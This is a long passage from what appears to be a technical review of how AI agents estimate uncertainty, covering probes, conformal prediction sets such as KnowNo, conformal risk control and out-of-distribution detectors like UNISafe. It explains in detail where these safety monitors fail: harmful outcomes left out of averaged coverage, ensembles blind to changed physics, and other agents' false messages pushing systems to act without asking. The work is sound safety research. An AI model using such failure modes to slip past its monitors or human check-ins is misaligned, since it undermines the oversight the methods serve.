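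Probes transfer even less well between models. Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium and got an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium itself. A GPT-2 Medium probe applied to GPT-2 scored 0.50, no better than chance. An agent developer will therefore probably need to train a new probe whenever the underlying model changes.

### Collecting the labels

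A developer could label a language world model's forecasts right or wrong by comparing them with ordinary logs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* already learns from such logs, which record what the environment returned after each action. But this method would label the forecast about the backup volume correct, because the terminal reported success, and a probe trained on these labels would learn to treat such deletions as safe.

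To catch that error, the developer has to record the job's failure a week later and trace it back to the deletion. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trains probes to find the step that caused a failure, but this training requires transcripts in which that step is already labeled. The training data should also cover several kinds of task so that the probe can transfer. It should include right and wrong forecasts from similar situations, so that the probe can't separate them by difficulty alone. Ruan and colleagues add that when the agent's tasks change, the developer has to refit both the probe and its thresholds on new labels.

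Harmful mispredictions are the hardest to collect because they are rare. Ruan and colleagues calculate how many successful runs a developer needs to show that a probe rarely stops a good one, and the same formula applies to harmful cases. If a probe really caught only a share ρ of them, it would catch n in a row with probability ρⁿ. To be 95% confident that the share is above ρ, the developer needs ρⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives:

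n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ

To show with 95% confidence that a probe catches at least 90% of harmful deletions, a developer needs to test it on 29 harmful cases and have it catch all of them. For 99%, it must catch 299 out of 299. If one deletion in a hundred does damage, finding that many cases takes about 2,900 deletions for the 90% target and 29,900 for the 99% target, on top of those used to train the probe. A safeguard that blocks suspicious deletions makes harmful cases even harder to collect, because the developer never finds out what the blocked deletions would have done.

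Coding agents' forecasts are easier to label because a developer can run the tests on a copy of the program after every edit. To label a forecast about deleting a storage volume the same way, a developer would have to copy the whole system, delete the volume in the copy and run every scheduled job. If the copy left out the monthly backup, the forecast would be labeled correct even if the deletion would break that backup.

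## How do conformal prediction sets tell a planner when to ask for help?

Conformal prediction uses records of how past forecasts turned out to build prediction sets that are guaranteed to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. A planner can then act if the set contains one option and ask a person if it contains several. In robot experiments, this rule reached its targets for correct plans with less help than similar rules that lacked a guarantee. But the guarantee is an average over cases, and the cases where the set misses the true outcome may be the harmful ones.

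### From past errors to a threshold

According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades. The version that most planners use, split conformal prediction, needs a set of past cases that played no part in training the model. For the agent that deletes idle storage volumes, it has four steps:

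1. The developer collects n past forecasts, each giving a probability for every possible outcome, and finds out what really happened.
2. Each forecast gets a score for how badly it fitted the truth. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.
3. The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate α and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the k-th score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
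4. For a new forecast, the set keeps every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 past forecasts and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, an outcome stays in the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 20%.

| Volume | Nothing breaks | Job fails | Data lost | Prediction set | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
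| A | 93% | 5% | 2% | nothing breaks | deletes |
| B | 70% | 25% | 5% | nothing breaks, job fails | asks |
| C | 45% | 30% | 25% | all three | asks |
| Backup | 95% | 4% | 1% | nothing breaks | deletes |

The agent deletes the backup volume without asking, because the true outcome, "job fails", has a score of 0.96 and is left out of the set.

When the options are outcomes, the size of the set is only a rough guide to whether the agent should ask for help. The agent can safely act when the set contains several harmless outcomes, but it should not act when the only member is "data lost". A set can also be empty. If the model is usually right, the threshold might be 0.1, and then no outcome for volume B reaches the required 90%. The agent should treat an empty set as a reason to ask.

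### Where the guarantee comes from

The proof needs one assumption, called exchangeability: shuffling the past cases and the new one would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition. For 99 past cases, the argument is short:

1. Add the new case's score, computed for its true outcome, to the 99 past scores. Nobody knows this score yet, but it exists.
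2. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%.
3. If it is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 past scores are below it. It can't exceed the 90th smallest past score, which is the threshold, so the set contains the true outcome.

Tied scores can only raise the coverage. Step 2 relies on exchangeability. If the past cases all came from a staging environment and the new one comes from production, the new score may tend to be higher than the others, and the chance that it falls below the threshold is no longer guaranteed.

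The proof doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model gets high nonconformity scores on past cases, which loosens the threshold and makes the sets larger, so the agent asks more often.

The method needs at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the only valid set is the one that contains every outcome. The 90% is an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. Long-run coverage with any one set of 99 cases varies around that average, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

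### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, might be told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and asks the model to choose one of the five by letter. The probabilities of the five letters are the model's confidence in the options, and the prediction set keeps the options that pass the conformal threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

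KnowNo's options are actions rather than consequences, and the correct option is the one the person wanted. The model chooses among options labeled with letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length. On simulated tasks with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", the robot needed help in 79% of cases when the model chose a letter and in 100% when the researchers scored whole sentences.

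The researchers compared KnowNo with a rule that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a chosen level. They tuned that level so both methods would plan equally well. The table shows the results on two real robots, one sorting toy food by a person's tastes and one working in an office kitchen.

| Robot and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Decisions with help |
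|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, adding up probabilities | none guaranteed | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, adding up probabilities | none guaranteed | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the alternatives. The largest reduction occurred only at certain success levels, in simulated tasks with vague directions such as "next to the bowl". On both real robots, the share of decisions that required help was 14 percentage points lower. The sorting robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of its trials, so people's help accounted for much of its success.

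The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target, because its movements failed about one time in seven. The guarantee covers only the choice of action. It assumes that the robot can carry out the action, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers correctly. Under those assumptions, it held even for GPT-3.5, which was badly suited to the method because it had a strong bias towards certain letters. Its plans were correct 87% of the time on the kitchen tasks, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

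A fixed calibration set needs an extra margin. KnowNo used 400 examples and tightened its threshold to be 99% sure of reaching the target with that particular set. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

### Covering every step of a task

The steps of a task are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as a single case. They score each calibration task as 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step. If the model gave the correct actions in a three-step sorting task probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

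The robot then applies one threshold at every step. With probability at least 1 − α, the threshold is loose enough for the hardest step of a new task, and therefore for all the others, so every set contains the correct action. As long as the set contains the correct action, the robot takes it, alone or with help, and reaches a situation that correct actions lead to, as in the calibration tasks. Labelling 400 such tasks took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single steps.

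Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured what happens without this precaution in agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. They first calibrated on individual steps pooled from many routes, with a 90% target. The sets for an agent called DUET contained the correct move at only 85% of steps in new buildings. Calibrating on the worst step of each route, with a looser threshold where the agent was less confident, raised this to 97% but increased the average set from 2.6 moves to 6.7.

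Large sets make it impractical to ask for help whenever more than one move remains, so the researchers let the agent act on sets up to a chosen size. Without help, DUET completed 71% of routes. When it asked at sets of more than eight moves, which happened at 32% of steps, it completed 91%. Asking at every set with more than one move raised completion to 99%, but meant asking at 69% of steps. The help came from a simulator that always gave the right move. Each answer also led the agent off the path it would have taken, and the coverage guarantee does not extend to these assisted routes.

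### Teams of robots and continuous movement

For a team of robots, the list of options can grow too long to score. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), the robots take turns choosing from the same 28 actions, and each robot is told the earlier choices. A single planner for two robots would have to compare 28 × 28 = 784 joint actions. In a small test with a 90% target, the robots that took turns needed help with 8% of decisions, compared with 30% for the joint planner.

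In a larger test with teams of up to 15 simulated household robots, the same method with a 90% target produced correct plans for 94.6% of missions and asked for help on 4.4% of decisions. With a 95% target, it produced correct plans for 96.6% of missions and asked for help on 8.1% of decisions. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the weaker Llama 2-7b raised the help rate at the 90% target to 25%.

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, don't choose from a short list of options. A conformal threshold can instead apply to an uncertainty signal, so that the robot asks for help whenever the signal exceeds the threshold. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared such a threshold with a trained classifier that uses four uncertainty measures for each token of a movement, including entropy, to estimate whether the robot needs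 help. An expert labelled each step of 160 runs in a toy kitchen by whether the movement contributed to the task.

| Method | Steps needing help that it caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on labelled steps | 78% | 80% |
| Classifier trained on whole-run outcomes | 19% | 85% |

The conformal threshold met its guarantee of missing at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms, and two in three of the threshold's alarms were false. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.45 for the threshold and 0.78 for the classifier trained on labelled steps. Conformal calibration only chooses the cut-off, so it can't add information to the signal. When the signal is weak, the cut-off for 80% recall lets through many false alarms.

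When the researchers moved the objects and added new ones, every method got worse. The conformal threshold still flagged most of the steps where the planner needed help, but its overall accuracy was near chance. Its guarantee no longer applied because the new runs were not exchangeable with the old ones.

### Average coverage and rare harm

A 95% coverage guarantee can hold even if the prediction sets miss every harmful outcome. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 forecasts, 20 of which concern deletions that would do harm. The guarantee allows 50 misses on average, which could include all 20 harmful outcomes and 30 harmless ones. The sets would still cover 97% of the harmless outcomes.

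This could plausibly happen, because misses are by definition the cases in which the model assigned the true outcome too little probability, and a model trained mostly on harmless deletions will tend to assign harm a low probability. One of KnowNo's kitchen examples shows how a bias can produce a confident set. The robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. The set contained only the top drawer, apparently because the model was biased towards it, so the robot did not ask. The person did want the top drawer in that case, but the robot had no information indicating this.

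In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) combined the answers of four open language models to multiple-choice questions and calibrated the prediction sets for 90% coverage. Coverage was only 13% on the tenth of questions where the models gave the right answer the least probability, but nobody can identify those questions without knowing the answers. On the tenth where the models reported the least confidence, coverage was 92%. Most of the sets that left out the right answer were therefore for questions on which the models seemed fairly sure, and an agent that asked for help only when its confidence was low would not have caught them.

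A developer would prefer 95% coverage in each situation, which is called conditional coverage. No method can provide this in a useful form without further assumptions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* attributes the proof to Vovk, Lei and Wasserman. When situations vary continuously, the agent's exact situation has almost certainly never occurred before, so the calibration data contains no cases that show how forecasts fail in it.

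### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Mondrian conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for each of a few groups. The developer divides the calibration cases into groups and computes a threshold for each, so the same proof applies within every group. The agent must be able to tell which group a new case belongs to, so the groups can be "production" and "staging", or "delete" and "copy", but not "deletions that will turn out to be harmful".

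A variant avoids this problem by grouping past cases by their true outcome. The agent decides whether to include "data lost" in a new set by comparing that outcome's score with a threshold computed only from past cases in which data was lost. Among future cases of data loss, at least 95% of the sets will then include that outcome, which is much closer to the guarantee an agent needs to avoid harm.

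This method, like testing probes, needs a lot of data. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 past cases of data loss, which takes about 1,900 deletions if one in a hundred loses data. Even then, the prediction sets may be too large to be useful. With 20 cases and a 95% target, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. If the model gave data loss a probability of only 0.1% in one of those cases, the prediction set will include data loss whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.1%, and the agent will ask about nearly every deletion.

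### Limiting the expected loss

Counting misses treats a failed report and a destroyed database alike. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) limits the average size of a loss instead. The developer defines a setting λ that makes the agent more cautious as it rises, and a loss L(λ) for each past case, which can never exceed some maximum B. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

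The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α. The extra B accounts for the possibility that the new case has the largest possible loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, 99 cases and α = 0.1 allow nine misses, so the threshold is again the 90th score.

Suppose that a harmful deletion costs $5,000, that asking first always prevents it, and that the developer accepts an expected loss of $10 per deletion. With 999 past cases, the losses can total at most $5,000, so the chosen setting can let through one harmful deletion. With fewer than 499 cases, the B term alone exceeds the limit, and no setting qualifies even if the agent would have caused no loss. If the worst loss is $1 million, the minimum rises to 99,999 cases. The guarantee is therefore hardest to obtain for rare and very costly accidents.

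Extra caution must also never increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the developer set. An agent that only decides whether to ask will usually meet the condition, but one that replaces a risky action with another may not. For example, a more cautious agent might move a volume to slow storage instead of deleting it, and the move might make a backup job time out. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses agents whose caution setting changes which actions they are likely to take.

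*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one way to restore the guarantee, which is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This is of little use when more caution often increases the loss, because the replacement losses are then high at every setting.

### Options missing from the list

A prediction set can contain only listed options. If the language model forecasts "the bill falls" or "permission denied" and never considers a failed backup, no threshold will put the failed backup in the set. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", is meant to cover such gaps. When it stays in the set with others, the robot asks for help, and the person can supply the missing action. An agent that predicts consequences could add "something else happens" in the same way, but this helps only if the model gives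 that option enough probability when the actual outcome is missing from the list.

The list is less likely to contain a valid choice when the task is harder. Wang, He and Kantaros asked GPT-3.5 to generate four joint actions for a team of robots at each step. The list contained a valid choice in 95% of steps for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Longer lists barely helped with three robots, where the figure was 52% for six options and 48% for ten. A planner that works from such lists can reach a 90% target only by asking for help at most steps. The 28 fixed actions avoided this problem because the researchers already knew everything a robot could do, but such a complete list is rarely available for an agent on a company's servers.

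### Conditions that change after calibration

When new cases differ from the calibration cases, a developer can give more weight to the past cases that resemble the new ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, do this for text. They convert old and new prompts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its output gives each past case a weight w, which is high if the prompt looks like the new ones. Past case i then counts for a share

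wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + λ)

of the total, where λ is now the largest of the weights. The remaining share goes to an imaginary case with an infinite score. The threshold is the score at which the shares, added from the smallest score up, reach 1 − α. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose that 9 of 99 past deletions resemble those in production and have a weight of 1, while 90 come from staging and have a weight of 0.1. The 99 cases then carry about as much information as 33 equally weighted ones. If only 4 have a weight of 1 and the other 95 have a weight of 0.01, the imaginary case has 17% of the total weight and the past cases have only 83%. No finite threshold can then reach 90%, so every set contains every outcome and the agent always asks, which is sensible when it has almost no relevant experience.

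Lin and colleagues evaluated 16 language models by calibrating on one school or university subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Ordinary conformal sets often fell short of the 90% coverage target, and for several models they fell short on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model and made the sets modestly larger. It requires a batch of prompts from the new subject, but not their answers. The remaining shortfall depends on how differently the model's scores behave on the new subject, which nobody can measure without those answers.

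Weighting can't help when the question stays the same but the model's response to it changes. Hu and Su calibrated four models while each answered questions alone, then showed them messages in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. For the combined system, average coverage fell to 76%, but it fell from 87% to 47% on one group of questions where the models had assigned little probability to the right answer. When the other agents all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. A storage agent could have the same problem if its developer calibrated it alone and it later read another agent's note that the volumes were unused.

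The false messages could also stop the system from asking for help. When they changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only that wrong answer 12% of the time, and an agent following the rule would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model tested, the figure was 71%.

Weighting the questions left the threshold unchanged because the questions themselves had not changed. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage was still well below 90% for three of the four. Recalibrating on answers that the models gave after reading such messages restored 90% coverage, but the developer would have to know in advance that the messages were coming. The system also then acted without help on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when it was calibrated and tested without the messages.

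## Can an agent tell that it is in an unfamiliar environment?

Recalibrating an agent's prediction sets can restore their coverage after conditions change, but the developer first has to know that conditions have changed. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to detect such changes automatically, usually by measuring how well the current situation matches the training data. These detectors often catch an environment that looks unfamiliar, but they can miss a change in what an action does if the environment still looks familiar. In a 2026 robot experiment, the uncertainty signal even fell after such a change.

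### Distance, reconstruction and disagreement

One way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to measure its distance from the training data. A network converts each situation into a list of features, h. The developer computes the average μ of these features over the training data and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new situation is:

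distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Suppose the only features are a storage volume's size and how long it has been idle. In the training data, sizes average 100 gigabytes with a standard deviation of 20, idle times average 30 days with a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.8. A 140-gigabyte volume idle for 50 days has a distance of 2.1, but one of the same size idle for only 10 days has a distance of 6.3, because large volumes in recent use were rare in the training data. An alarm at a distance of 4 would flag only the second volume. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or fit a more flexible model of where the training data is dense.

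A detector can also check whether a model can reconstruct its input. An encoder compresses an image and a decoder rebuilds it. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the encoder has seen few similar images. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated control tasks. Such a model may put the agent and the goal in the right places in a maze that was not in its training data, but draw the walls of a maze it has seen before. Average reconstruction quality was 38.3 decibels on ten familiar tasks and 17.3 on ten new ones, which means the squared error was roughly a hundred times larger on the new tasks.

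However, whether reconstruction error reveals an unfamiliar task depends on the encoder. Hansen and Wang also tested Wan 2.1, an encoder and decoder that its developers had trained on far more video. It reconstructed the new tasks as accurately as the familiar ones, so its error would not have shown that they were unfamiliar. But a world model trained on the 200 tasks would still have had no training data on how actions work in the new ones.

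A threshold on ensemble disagreement, like the one that triggers the HALT state, can serve as a detector too.

### UNISafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such a threshold to keep robots away from situations that their world model cannot predict. In one example, a simulated car must avoid a region missing from the training data. When the world model predicts what happens as the car drives into that region, the predicted car jumps back to safe ground. A planner that relied on this prediction would consider the route safe.

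Their method, UNISafe, has five steps:

1. The developer trains a world model on recordings of the robot, then trains five or ten small networks to predict the world model's next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. Each imagined step gets a score for how much the networks' forecasts disagree. The score has the same form as mutual information in the entropy split, but with a different measure of entropy.
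3. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for the score, using recordings that the developer kept out of training. Each recording counts as one case, as whole tasks did in KnowNo.
4. Any imagined step above the threshold counts as a failure, just like a collision or a toppled block.
5. The developer trains a safety monitor inside the world model. It estimates whether the robot could still avoid every failure from a given state by acting as safely as possible. If a proposed action would lead to a state where the answer is no, a fallback policy takes over.

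The guarantee from step 3 covers only false alarms. On recordings like those used for calibration, the score will rarely exceed the threshold. There is no guarantee about what share of unfamiliar situations the detector will catch, because the calibration data contains no examples of them.

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car, using 1,000 training recordings in which the car never entered the unsafe region. They computed which states were actually unsafe, so they could check the safety monitor directly. The table compares different ways of scoring unfamiliarity.

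| Score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states caught |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's disagreement score | 93% | 95% |
| Variance of the networks' average predictions | 88% | 97% |
| Density of the state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Density of the state alone | 99% | 56% |

The last detector did badly because the imagined car lands in a state that looks familiar, so a detector has to examine the step that led there, including the action. Detection also depended heavily on the threshold. When the researchers raised it by 0.3, the monitor caught only 43% of unsafe states.

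A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with variance as the score | 54% | 18% | 28% |
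| UNISafe with density as the score | 66% | 24% | 10% |

By treating unfamiliar predictions as failures, UNISafe reduced the failure rate by a third compared with a filter that covered only known failures. But the arm still failed one time in five, and UNISafe intervened about five times as often as that filter. Using variance gave slightly fewer failures, mostly because the arm more often didn't finish the task. In a test with a real robot playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer of them toppled it with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures.

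Seo and colleagues note that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation, and that the small networks may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and encounters no unknown disturbance while working. The second assumption rules out the slippery floor that caused trouble in the later experiment.

### Signals from a single generative model

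Hansen and Wang detect prediction errors without an ensemble. They call a prediction a "hallucination" if it looks plausible but does not match reality, and they distinguish three kinds. The encoder may misrepresent the scene, the model may ignore the action, or an imagined rollout may drift into impossible events, such as the ball in the video game Pong returning to play after a point. A world model that ignored actions would be useless to the storage agent, because it would make the same forecast whether or not the agent deleted the volume.

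They propose three signals, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- **Decode-and-re-encode residual.** The model decodes its predicted latent state ẑ into an image and encodes that image again. The signal is the distance between the two latent states, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. A prediction that does not correspond to any image the model can draw will change on the way.
- **Instability of the generation process.** The model produces each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and at every step it has an estimate of the final result. The signal measures how much that estimate still changes in the second half of the process.
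- **Variance across random seeds.** The model makes the same prediction several times from different starting noise, and the signal is the spread of the results.

Scenes with a lot of movement raise all three signals even when the predictions are good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by the average change between consecutive latent states in the task.

They tested the signals on about 9,000 unseen 24-frame sequences from the training tasks. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's error relative to a baseline that repeats the last frame. The next table shows AUROCs for two yes-or-no labels. A model "ignores the action" if shuffling the actions raises its prediction error by less than 10%, and its rollout "diverges" if it is no better than repeating the last frame.

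| Signal | Ignores the action | Diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Decode-and-re-encode residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Variance across seeds | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The signals were hardly better at detecting divergence than a measure of motion, which contains no information about the model. This may be because of how divergence is defined. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, so still scenes will often count as divergent, and dividing by motion raises the signals in those scenes. The results also seem to depend partly on differences between tasks. The number of training frames for a task had an AUROC of 0.60 for ignored actions. Because this number is the same for every sequence in a task, its AUROC could not have been above 0.5 if the test had compared only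 sequences from the same task. As with probes that recognise difficult tasks, it is unclear how well the signals would identify bad predictions within one task.

The residual responded to new environments. It averaged 3.9 on the ten new tasks before the model had trained on them. Hansen and Wang then had the agent collect 50 recordings per task by seeking out situations where the residual was high. After the model trained on these, the average fell to 1.1. In planning tests on the new tasks, this model scored 0.33, compared with 0.23 for a model trained on random actions and 0.36 for one trained on expert recordings. The residual was therefore good enough to show where more data would help. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly caused by missing data, but they tested only one design of world model, with 350 million parameters, in simulation.

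### Finding the wrong part of a prediction

*MEND*, the detector that scores whether the environment could reach a predicted state, also scores each patch of the predicted image. It uses a network trained on real pairs of consecutive states to remove noise added to the second state. Given a world model's prediction, the network estimates how far each patch would have to move to make the state a plausible successor of the current one. The size of the whole correction is the detection score, and the corrections to individual patches show which parts of the prediction to distrust.

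This training needs no examples of wrong predictions. On two simulated navigation tasks, the detector's AUROC was 0.80 and 0.69, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple density model. An error only had to be above the median to count as wrong. The detector's average precision for finding the wrong patches was 0.71 and 0.87, where chance is 0.50. The second task, which had worse detection but better localisation, was a maze in which the errors were confined to a small area around the agent.

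A map of suspicious patches could be more useful to an agent than an alarm. If the errors are all in the background, a robot can continue, but if they surround the object it is about to grasp, it should look again. *MEND* does not test this use.

The method relies on wrong predictions looking unlike any real successor state. The developers also tried to detect predictions that are possible but do not follow from the chosen action. They trained a model to infer the action from the states before and after it, but this did no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). The world model had used the action to make its predictions, so even the wrong ones were consistent with that action.

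### When the same action has a new result

All these detectors look for unfamiliar inputs or implausible predictions. Statisticians distinguish two ways a new environment can differ from the training data. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule connecting them to outcomes stays the same. In concept shift, the rule changes, so the same input leads to a different outcome.

Suppose the storage agent moves to a provider with an unfamiliar control panel, where deletion works as before. This is covariate shift, and a distance-based detector should flag the new panel. Now suppose a software update changes the delete command so that it erases a volume at once instead of moving it to a recycle bin for 30 days. If the command, the description of the volume and the confirmation message are unchanged, this is pure concept shift, and any detector that reads only those inputs will give the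 same score as before the update.

*Nothing to Disagree About* tests both kinds of change on a simulated robot. In the Push-T task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table. The world model, DINO-WM, has the frozen-encoder design described earlier and predicts the next latent state from the last three camera frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the action. The researchers trained an ensemble of three predictors. They also trained a readout that converts latent states into the block's position, so they could measure errors in physical distance instead of distance between features.

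They ran 200 pairs of simulations with the same starting position and actions, and changed the environment partway through one simulation in each pair. The ensemble predicted one step ahead from real camera frames, which gave it a chance to detect the change. It could not have done this during an imagined plan, when changes in the real world never enter the model's input. The table compares each quantity with its value in the unchanged simulation.

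| Change | Physical error | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| Friction added between pusher and block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Unexpected shove | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |
| Different lighting, same physics | 1.04 times | 1.13 times |

The lighting change had no physical effect, yet it raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did. The 1.04 comes from the readout's error on the relit image. The figures for the shove are from the step when it happened, before any camera frame showed it. Two steps later, when the displaced block was visible in the model's input, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal value.

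An agent that relied on disagreement would have been least cautious when its predictions were worst. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged simulations flagged only 2% of those with a slippery floor. The observed prediction error about doubled on the slippery floor, but an agent can compute that error only after it has acted.

Disagreement was still useful while the environment stayed the same. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead. It also tended to rise when the block moved faster. The block moved about twice as far on the slippery floor, which makes the result there more surprising. When the researchers compared steps with similar amounts of movement, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor at every level.

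### Why the ensemble missed the slippery floor

The camera features might not have contained any sign of the slippery floor, or the predictors might have failed to use it. The researchers first trained a simple classifier on the same features the world model receives. It distinguished the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77, so the features contained at least some of the information.

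They then altered the predictors' input. The current frame, the action and the pusher's current position and velocity stayed real, but the two earlier frames changed in one of two ways:

- **No motion.** Copies of the current frame replaced the earlier frames, which removed every sign that the block was moving. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%, both for the three predictors and for the original DINO-WM model.
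- **Another scene.** Frames from a different simulation replaced the earlier ones. This raised the error by 6 to 65% and disagreement by 24 to 28%.

The predictors therefore used the content of earlier frames but made almost no use of how the block had moved between them, and that movement is the only sign that a floor is slippery.

The training data did little to teach the predictors to estimate friction from recent movement. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action are nearly enough to predict the next frame. Friction was also the same in every training recording. The researchers conclude that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem, because its members would still not use recent movement as evidence of friction. They suggest using predictors that estimate properties such as friction from recent movement, as some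 walking robots already do. Training on several levels of friction would probably fix this case, but the next environment might differ in some other property that never varied in training.

These results come from one task and one world model. The three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, and their prediction errors were larger. A better-trained ensemble would have different alarm rates, although the original model's insensitivity to motion suggests that the ensemble would still miss the same evidence. The classifier may have detected differences in the block's path instead of the floor itself. The readout's own error, typically 4.8 pixels, was large compared with the normal prediction error of 7.9 pixels, but correcting for it made the slippery-floor effect slightly stronger.

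An agent can also plan for hidden changes without detecting them. In Seo and Bajcsy (2026), *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, a robot chooses actions that remain safe under the worst next state that its world model considers plausible. For example, when the robot serves a fried egg, the same movement might slide the egg onto the plate or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. Out-of-distribution detection is used instead to exclude imagined states that could not really occur, so the robot does not become too cautious. On a real robot arm, the method reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. But the world model learns the range of plausible results from its training data. If friction never varied in that data, as in Push-T, the range would probably not include the effects of a slippery floor.

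### Unfamiliar websites and changed commands

Methods for detecting unfamiliar text already exist. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses information from individual tokens to detect inputs unlike a language model's training data, such as a cooking recipe given to a model that summarises news. It improved detection for summarisation and translation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that compares how probable a text is under a language model before and after fine-tuning on a particular kind of data. A developer could fine-tune a model on logs of familiar websites and flag pages that the fine-tuning did not make more probable.

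There seem to be few, if any, published tests of detectors for unfamiliar environments on agents that use websites or command lines. Even a good detector would mainly detect covariate shift, which is a change in the inputs an agent sees rather than in what its actions do. It might flag an unfamiliar website where every button does what its label suggests, but miss a familiar delete command that has started erasing data permanently.

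Several 2026 benchmarks instead test whether a language agent notices by itself that its environment has changed. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), eight models made decisions under a hidden rule, which they could investigate by running test cases. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One factor stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third reversed its effect. The agents described the rule before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36% of the episodes that could be compared, and in 66% of those for GPT-6 Luna.

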